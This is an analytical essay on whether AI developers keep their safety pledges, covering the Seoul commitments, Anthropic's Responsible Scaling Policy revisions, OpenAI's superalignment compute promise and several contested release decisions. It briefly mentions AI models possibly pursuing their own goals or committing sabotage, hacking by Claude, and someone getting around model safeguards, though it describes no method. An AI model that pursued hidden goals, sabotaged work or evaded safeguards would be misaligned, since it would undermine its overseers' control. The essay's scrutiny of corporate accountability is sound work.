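The companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's detailed tables give an average of 23%, because Palantir has full marks in them but none in the text.) They did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) repeated both findings. But half of the companies automatically got the points for marking content because they made no audio or image models. Without those companies, the average falls to 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

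A low score doesn't show that a company broke its commitments. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to disclose anything, and even on that one they averaged 64%. A company might guard its weights well and say little about it, because a detailed description could help a thief. The scores can also be too high, since the researchers couldn't check whether the companies' documents were true. And the commitments were so ambiguous that the two people scoring each item independently agreed on only 76% of items before discussing the rest with colleagues.

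### Who published a safety framework

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Outsiders can easily check whether each company did.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the companies that month. According to its press release, reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), most of the original sixteen signatories had not done everything they had promised. The group named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them. Meta had published a framework by then, so the group was judging what the frameworks contained as well as whether they existed.

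Four more companies signed the commitments after the Seoul summit, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve published frameworks that December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) therefore counted eight missing, including those of all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), named only six companies that had failed to publish. The difference seems to be IBM and Samsung, which signed but appear on neither the paper's list of companies that had published nor its list of those that hadn't.

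Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, still had no public framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In a reply quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral complained that the Index penalizes open models, which customers can fit with their own safety controls, but didn't mention the missing framework. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice, whose signatories must give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have one that the public can't see, although it promised at Seoul to publish one.

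### Grading the frameworks and the companies

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI then graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a good deal just by copying their competitors.

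These scores measure what a company has put in writing. A company could score well with a detailed document that it ignored, or badly with a thin one despite having careful engineers. This partly explains why Meta finished slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whose framework relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

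The AI Safety Index draws on more evidence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including public documents, press reports and test results. They also sent each company a survey, and five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

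The grades reflect how adequate the experts considered a company's practices, not whether it kept its promises. DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, got an F for safety frameworks. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe. A company can lose credit on both without breaking any promise.

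Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. A less worried panel might have given higher grades for preparedness against extreme risks, where no company scored above a D+, but it would almost certainly have agreed that Mistral's framework was missing. The Index also reports that four of the leading companies had formally weakened their pledges to pause development, though openly changing a promise is different from breaking it.

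### Promises with a number or a date

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than a year later both leaders of the team resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received the promised share, according to people familiar with its work. Quartz, summarizing that report, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment. In April 2026 Tech Brew relayed a *New Yorker* report that the team had received only about 1% or 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

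Even this promise was less precise than it looked. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never settled whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Comparing the promised 20% with the 1% or 2% in the *New Yorker* also requires knowing what each is a percentage of. If OpenAI's computing power had grown fivefold, to take an invented figure, 20% of the original amount would have been 4% of the new total. If OpenAI hadn't just disbanded the team, it could also have said in May 2024 that it still had three years to deliver.

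The anonymous sources agree that the team got far less than it expected, and OpenAI has published no figures that contradict them. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI didn't keep the promise, but weaker evidence about why OpenAI made it. The leaders may have promised a large number to attract researchers. They may also have meant the promise in July 2023 and then given the chips to paying customers when demand grew, which would be a case of mixed motives.

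Wang and colleagues could not include any of this in their audit, because the pledge wasn't among the White House commitments and they didn't use press reports. OpenAI received the point for advancing safety research and the highest overall score.

It is also easy to check whether a developer published a safety report on time, because a model's release has a date. Developers usually publish one, called a model card or system card, describing how they tested a new model and what they found. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without one, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues note. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card about six weeks after the release. If Hendrycks was right, an auditor would have been wrong to conclude from the missing report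 that xAI hadn't tested the model, but xAI still let people use the model before they could read the results.

Google and OpenAI have had similar lapses. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. Both explanations may be reasonable, since nobody expects a long report on every minor update. But the companies decide which releases are experimental and which models are frontier models, so they can also decide when a report is due.

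### Wording that an outsider can find broken

Whether anyone can catch a company breaking a promise depends largely on how the company worded it. These examples come from METR's collection, the AI Safety Index and the Seoul commitments:

| Promise | Could an outsider find it broken? |
|---|---|
| xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" | No, because ignoring them would break nothing |
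| OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Only in an extreme case, because OpenAI decides what is sufficient |
| Meta will publish a description of how it intends each frontier model to behave | Not easily, because the quoted promise has no deadline (Meta had published nothing by June 2026) |
| Seoul signatories will publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Yes |

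Under SB 53 too, a developer that says only that it "may" use a procedure can hardly violate the law by not using it. The law may even encourage vague wording, because a company that makes a precise promise is easier to fine. A company could therefore follow its lawyers' advice to write vaguely whether its intentions are good or bad.

Stelling and colleagues allow that vague language may be a practical response to technical uncertainty. Nobody knows exactly how much help with biology makes a model dangerous, so a company could honestly struggle to set a numerical limit. But a company knows who can stop a release, and most frameworks still don't make clear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for managing these risks. If a company is vague even about things it could easily specify, technical uncertainty is a less convincing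 explanation.

### What the results show about motive

Every company in Wang and colleagues' study reported what its models could do. A company that cared nothing about safety would have done the same, because describing a model's abilities helps to sell it. These reports are therefore almost no evidence that a company cares about safety (the likelihood ratio is close to one). The same is true whenever a company promises to keep doing what it already does.

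Some failures are just as uninformative. The White House asked every company to protect unreleased model weights, including companies that mostly don't develop models. Other companies may have failed because the promise was too vague to follow, or because they lacked the staff or money to keep it. Bad faith is a better explanation when a company understood a clear promise, had the means to keep it, benefited from the publicity and then did nothing. Very few public cases meet all these conditions. The superalignment pledge comes closest, but it was not entirely clear, and only people inside OpenAI know what the company thought it could spare.

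To find out whether a promise changed anything, an auditor needs to know what the company would have done without it. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, so signing early probably didn't cause the difference. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show what they changed because of it.

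An auditor could estimate the effect by comparing companies that signed with similar companies that didn't. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 70% of the signatories already let outside experts test their models before they signed and 85% did so a year later. Over the same year, the share among the other companies rose from 40% to 50%. The promise might then account for

(85 − 70) − (50 − 40) = 5 percentage points.

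The signatories might have gained the other ten points without signing. This calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful if the most committed companies were also the most willing to sign.

The Seoul commitments allow a rough comparison of this kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they signed, so at most nine of the twelve frameworks can have resulted from the promise. Companies announced more than half of the twelve in 2025, the deadline year, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, still had none in June 2026. The promise probably led some companies to publish, or at least to publish sooner, although lawmakers in Europe and California were also moving towards requiring frameworks. But a company that cared only about its reputation would also have wanted to meet a deadline that governments and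 journalists were watching.

Model weight security could reveal more about motive, because it is expensive and customers can't easily see it. A company may just want to protect valuable property, though. And auditors who rely on public documents would give a zero to a company that spent heavily on security without telling anyone.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could inspect the security directly. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty for companies to fix the faults the testers find. Inspection would also make good security weaker evidence of a company's motives. A company that expects inspectors has a reason to protect its weights whether or not it cares about the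 danger, so the best evidence of motive would be what the inspectors learned about its security in the years before they arrived.

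## Commitments rewritten when they became expensive

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. An auditor who compares the company's conduct only with its current policy will then find nothing wrong, so it helps to ask when and why the policy changed. A careful company should loosen a safeguard when it learns that a danger is smaller than it feared. But if the evidence of danger stays the same or grows, and the company loosens the promise just as it becomes hard to keep, self-interest is the more likely reason. The company may want to protect its revenue or its influence over the rest of the industry.

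### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or hold back new ones, if its ability to build them ever exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the corresponding ASL. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

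The policy always allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in response to competitors, and Anthropic widened this exception over time. Williams and Freund trace the changes in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

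Anthropic also changed two smaller promises shortly before they would have applied. Its public revision log (Anthropic, 2026) shows that on 31 March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to work out the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. About two months later, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. On 14 May, days before that activation, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to guard against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect it. This may well be right, but with the deadline a week away, Anthropic had a strong incentive to look for such an argument.

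### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026, in the same week as the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

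Anthropic removed the language that implied it would pause. It also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop hostile states from stealing model weights, into the recommendations. It abolished a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Had a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The safeguards already in operation stayed in place, as Williams and Freund stress.

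Anthropic abolished this threshold just as its models were getting close to it. Two weeks earlier, the company had concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". But Anthropic had already volunteered to write a sabotage risk report for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of that announcement. It was therefore already doing some of what the threshold would have required.

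Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it says are not "hard commitments". It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its own staff use, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and only if Anthropic has redacted so much that the public couldn't judge its conclusions. Three further promises depend on competitors:

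| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall protection, and delay until it does |
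| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, and it decides for itself whether either has arisen. Neither covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears.

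### The reasons Anthropic gave

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it said that the danger thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous either. Even a long laboratory trial had given unclear results. It also said that governments had moved slowly, in a political climate hostile to regulation, and that a company acting alone might find the strictest safeguards impossible. On the last point it cited a RAND report, which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

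In the policy itself, Anthropic's main argument was about competition. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

According to Williams and Freund, another reason for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause. This is a real argument for removing the penalty, though Anthropic could instead have let outsiders make that judgment.

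Anthropic says it changed the promise because it expected that keeping it on its own would be too difficult or would do more harm than good. It did not say that AI had turned out to be less dangerous than it thought in 2023. Its evidence had become harder to interpret and, if anything, more worrying. This account explains what prompted the revision but not the motive. A pause would have reduced both Anthropic's revenue and its influence over safety, and a company that cared about losing only one of them would have rewritten the policy in much the same way.

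### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and version 3.4, dated 8 July, was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Some changes strengthened the policy. Since April, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose its directors, has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Others loosened it. Anthropic now has to show the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance, saying that some of the information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

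Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also says that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in situations its promises about competitors don't cover. Anthropic had added a statement to this effect in April and called it a clarification. The sentence leaves Anthropic free to pause but doesn't oblige it to.

The company has twice redefined the point at which AI is dangerously speeding up AI research. A model now crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient. The combined gain is

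3 × 3 = 9-fold.

Doubling the speed would mean making two years' progress in one, a gain of

9 × 9 = 81-fold.

In July, Anthropic clarified that progress must be faster than before, not just faster than it would have been without AI. Suppose last year's gain was ninefold, and human researchers alone would have managed only threefold this year because the easy discoveries were running out, but AI tools kept the gain at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the speed of progress, since two threefold years make a ninefold gain, but no model would have crossed this part of the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect when progress starts to accelerate, which is a coherent reason for the definition. But the rule on outside review and the two promises to delay apply only to models that cross the threshold, so a narrower definition also postpones them.

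A new promise about biological and chemical weapons shows why one can't simply count the revisions as stricter or weaker. Version 3.0 concerned models that could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far worse than COVID-19. The May revision raises the threshold to models that could substitute for scarce world-leading experts, but lowers it by including weapons only as bad as COVID-19.

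Anthropic has met at least one of its new goals. It had planned to develop an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, and the method had to match all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself, but it had said it was only moderately confident of solving this research problem.

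### Did Anthropic break its word?

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's policy always allowed revisions, but argues that the company let people believe it was binding and benefited from their belief. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger has since said that he meant only that the policy clearly stated where the limits were, and was not promising that they would never change.

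Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, led the rewriting. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he concedes that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He also points out that Anthropic had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

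Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception for competitors, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because an honest account of a company's constraints is better than a commitment it won't follow. They still regret losing the promise, because a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. They doubt that admitting to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report would have the same effect.

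Even the critics largely agree that Anthropic was right to say in February that it wouldn't keep its promise. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing this before breaking it. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but says that people who break promises should be held accountable.

The defence of honesty seems to justify the choice Anthropic made in 2026, but not the impression it had given since 2023. During those years the stronger promise helped reassure critics and persuade some people that they could work there in good conscience. If Anthropic had said from the start that it would pause only when its competitors were also careful, it would have had less trust to lose. Mowshowitz now thinks that the company offers "no commitments, only statements of intent". Because no court can enforce such a promise, the penalty for breaking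 it is a loss of trust, and Anthropic has incurred part of that penalty.

### How other developers' promises depend on rivals

OpenAI had added a similar exception almost a year earlier, in its revised Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

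OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's new position in that OpenAI may relax its strict standard only after a rival has released something dangerous, which outsiders can see. Anthropic starts from a lower standard without waiting for anyone to behave badly, and promises to raise it if its rivals are careful or far behind. The two policies would lead to the same result if a careless rival had already released a dangerous model, but not if everyone merely expected a rival to release one.

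Google DeepMind made its policy conditional in February 2025, a year before Anthropic did. It described the safeguards in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The same month, Meta built a comparison with rivals into its danger thresholds. Its framework reserves the most serious category for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that only matches what a rival already offers might not qualify. xAI has had less need of an exception because its wording, "may utilize," is already noncommittal.

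If several companies have such exceptions, one careless release could lower standards throughout the industry. The first company's release would give a second grounds to relax its safeguards, and a third could then point to both. OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than the rival would slow this down. Each company could also truthfully say that it was adding only a little to the danger, even if the combined increase was large. Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse. Other leading companies have also weakened their pledges to pause, but this doesn't show who was following whom.

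Google has also withdrawn a promise that didn't depend on its rivals. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025 it removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead AI development. In place of the ban, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

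Between 2018 and Google's revision, governments came to want much more military AI, and competitors became willing to sell it. OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses a year before Google's change. Google did not argue that AI weapons had become less harmful. Judged by what prompted it, Google's revision looks at least as much like a response to commercial pressure as Anthropic's does, though Google's executives may sincerely have come to think that democracies needed their help.

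The argument from competition also works less well for Google's promise not to build weapons. Anthropic had promised to pause in order to make a catastrophe less likely, so the promise defeats its own purpose if pausing alone would make one more likely. But people who refuse to build weapons often do so because they don't want to take part, and a rival's willingness to sell weapons doesn't give them a reason to start.

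### The Athenian argument and the modern one

The Athenians told the Melians that anyone with the same power would act as they did, attributing their conduct to a law of nature. An AI developer makes a similar move when it attributes its conduct to the race, saying that less careful rivals would set the pace if it stopped. Every leading developer can name the others as the reason it can't stop. But in both cases the speaker is one of the causes of the situation it describes. Athens was a large part of the reason that Greek cities lived in fear of stronger ones. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes the same complaint about Anthropic, that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, it induces others to race too.

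Unlike Athens, which offered no condition under which it would have left Melos alone, Anthropic says it would accept stricter limits if its competitors did. Competitors or governments can test that claim by offering such limits. AI companies can also ask governments to bind all of them, whereas no government above the Greek cities could have restrained both Athens and Sparta. Amodei has asked for such rules, though Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic was pushing for them less hard than its own argument required.

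Another difference is that the Athenians were telling a victim to surrender, while a developer usually addresses customers, staff, officials and the public, and doesn't threaten them. This difference matters, but less than it seems to, because the public would suffer in a catastrophe and has had little say in whether to run the risk.

Most importantly, the developer may be right about its rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and that 2 percentage points of this come from a careful company's own models. If the company stops, those 2 points disappear. But if careless rivals take the lead and the company's safety research ends, the rest of the risk might rise by 3 points, bringing the total to 11%. If it rises by only 1 point, the total falls to 9% and the company should stop. The argument from competition therefore depends on an estimate of what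 would happen without the company, and executives whose wealth depends on continuing are poorly placed to make that estimate impartially. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic relies partly on its rivals' risks to justify going ahead, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report, which would at least let outsiders check the reasoning. Its board and the Trust must approve the report.

### Telling a constraint from an excuse

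If competition is a real constraint, a company should become more cautious when the constraint loosens. The clearest test would come if Anthropic had a highly capable model and a clear lead. It has promised to delay under those conditions, and refusing to do so would be strong evidence that competition had been an excuse. Finding reasons to deny that the conditions had been met would be weaker evidence, but would count for more each time it happened. Anthropic may face this choice soon. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy just before it sold shares to the public in November.

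A constrained company should also support a rule that would bind it and its rivals equally, even if the rule would reduce its revenue. And it should keep the promises that competition doesn't affect, such as reporting honestly on its own models, giving reviewers full access and admitting when it misses a goal. If it weakened those promises too, the danger from careless rivals could not be the reason.

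Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period in a way that is "importantly costly". On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

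Anthropic made this delay without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which is some evidence of good faith and shows that competition hadn't made every unilateral delay impossible. But six weeks is short, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected a serious loss. Anthropic says it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If its safeguards aren't ready by then and a rival has released a stronger model, it will have to choose between releasing its model anyway and continuing to wait when waiting is likely to be expensive.

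## Choices that cost the developers something

Anthropic's six-week delay is one of several decisions that AI developers have described as sacrifices for safety. To judge such a decision, we need to know what the company expected to lose when it made it, which can differ a lot from what it actually lost. If a company didn't foresee a large loss, the loss shows little about its motives. A company that expected to lose heavily still deserves credit, even if the decision later made money.

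### Holding back Claude in 2022

By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, but used it only for research and private testing. The company said it didn't want to speed up the race to build more capable AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Anthropic began selling access to Claude in March 2023.

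CSET's case study of language models argues that Anthropic made its talk of caution more credible by giving up revenue for as long as it delayed, which is an installment cost. Helen Toner, who co-wrote CSET's report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious commercial reason to flatter a rival. Altman complained to her that the report criticized OpenAI.

In hindsight, Anthropic's delay was very expensive, since ChatGPT made OpenAI a household name, but few people foresaw that in 2022. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview, and its success surprised the company's own staff. Google had also kept a chatbot, LaMDA, from the general public, partly because it feared for its reputation. An ordinarily cautious business might therefore have waited too. Waiting also gave Anthropic some standing among the safety-minded researchers it wanted to hire. Sincere concern about safety still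 explains the delay slightly better, because a start-up that needs money has more reason than Google to sell what it has.

### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* gives Amodei's reasons: AI can turn data that anyone can buy into a full picture of a person's life, and current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons on their own. Anthropic was willing to help the military with nearly everything else.

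The Pentagon threatened to commandeer Anthropic's technology under the Defense Production Act, a law meant for wartime, or to label the company a supply-chain risk. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* notes that the government normally gives this label to companies from hostile countries, such as Huawei. Amodei said he would rather lose the contract, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label. Anthropic sued, calling the designation retaliation. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one set of punitive measures and wrote that no statute let the government call a company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while the case continued.

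Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million, because it had raised $30 billion from investors that February. The designation was much more dangerous, because it could have grown into a wider blacklist, and many large companies that buy AI also sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic was also antagonizing a government that could restrict its products. Some of its investors complained that Amodei wouldn't listen to experienced technology executives about the conflict, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of a report by The Information. If investors thought he was handling the fight badly, he probably wasn't following an obvious business strategy.

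Anthropic did gain something from refusing. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon instead, on terms PauseAI considers essentially the same as those Anthropic had refused. Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's offices, and more than 2.5 million people signed a petition to boycott ChatGPT. Altman then said that OpenAI would amend the deal to rule out intentional domestic surveillance. Anthropic's sales kept growing, and by August it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a reprint of Fortune's AI newsletter. Nobody knows how much of that growth came from admiration for the refusal, or how much more Anthropic would have sold with the Pentagon's goodwill.

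Anthropic might have refused for strategic reasons, to keep its staff, many of whom joined because of its principles. But OpenAI, Google and xAI also negotiated with the Pentagon, and PauseAI cites reports that all three signed with "minimal safeguards". If refusing had looked good for business, one of them would probably have tried it. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's brand depended more on keeping such promises, and its rivals could take over the work it lost. Even so, the refusal was considerably more likely if Anthropic was sincere than if it was acting strategically.

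PauseAI gives Anthropic credit for the refusal but considers it the bare minimum, and points out that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in the same week. Keeping that pledge could have cost the company far more than the Pentagon contract. PauseAI is less convincing when it says American law already restricts what Anthropic refused to allow. As Amodei noted, the government may lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, so Anthropic's exception ruled out something the law permits. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will take a serious risk for some of their principles. It is weaker evidence that they would do so to prevent an AI catastrophe, since someone could object to mass surveillance while dismissing the risk of catastrophe.

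### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic said it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through an arrangement it called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organizations that maintain important software, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair the flaws first. In June it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with extra safeguards.

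Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months. That is a long time in an industry where the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay Anthropic chose for safety may be shorter, since every developer spends some time testing a model and preparing to serve it. If this work would have taken six weeks anyway, Anthropic gave up about two and a half months for safety.

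The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially. Reason observes that it slowed rivals who might copy the model and made the company look like a responsible steward. The magazine calls Glasswing "a cartel" and worries that large companies could use talk of safety to shut out smaller ones, although it prefers the arrangement to waiting for regulators. Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the announcement was probably somewhere between superb marketing and proper caution. Anthropic would also have faced terrible publicity if a customer had used Mythos to break into a hospital or a power company.

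Events in June showed that an unsafe release could cost a developer money. According to Masnick, someone found a way around the new models' safeguards, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, alerted the government. The Trump administration then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both within days of their launch. Caution may therefore have protected Anthropic's revenue as well as the public. Principle and self-interest both predict some kind of restricted release, so they can be told apart only by the length of the delay, and outsiders don't know how long a purely commercial company would have waited.

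### Two lists of nine

Amodei mentioned the Mythos delay in an October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine things that made Anthropic look like any other company racing to build superintelligence. Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power, an in-house chip design team, the revised scaling policy, and a letter to Congress, since withdrawn, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfigured test rather than on the model's goals. Amodei answered that some of these were mistakes and others were normal business or followed from the strategy of staying at the frontier. He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic a lot of money and made AI safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces both lists.

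Calvin and Amodei each chose examples that suited his case, so the lengths of their lists don't show who is right. Some of Amodei's items also had commercial advantages. Anthropic loses customers by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, but the refusal also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from its models. It supports export controls on chips, which hold back the same competitors. It has also given 5% of its stock to a fund for the public benefit, which is a large gift but doesn't show that the company is careful about AI.

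The strict filters that stop Claude from helping people make biological weapons are a better example. They also block some legitimate questions from biologists, so the customers who notice them are mostly annoyed, and hardly anyone would notice if Anthropic made them a little weaker. Anthropic has a selfish reason to keep them, since a biological attack planned with Claude could ruin the company. But such an attack is a serious commercial risk only if the danger is real, and a company that keeps expensive filters for that reason presumably believes the danger is real.

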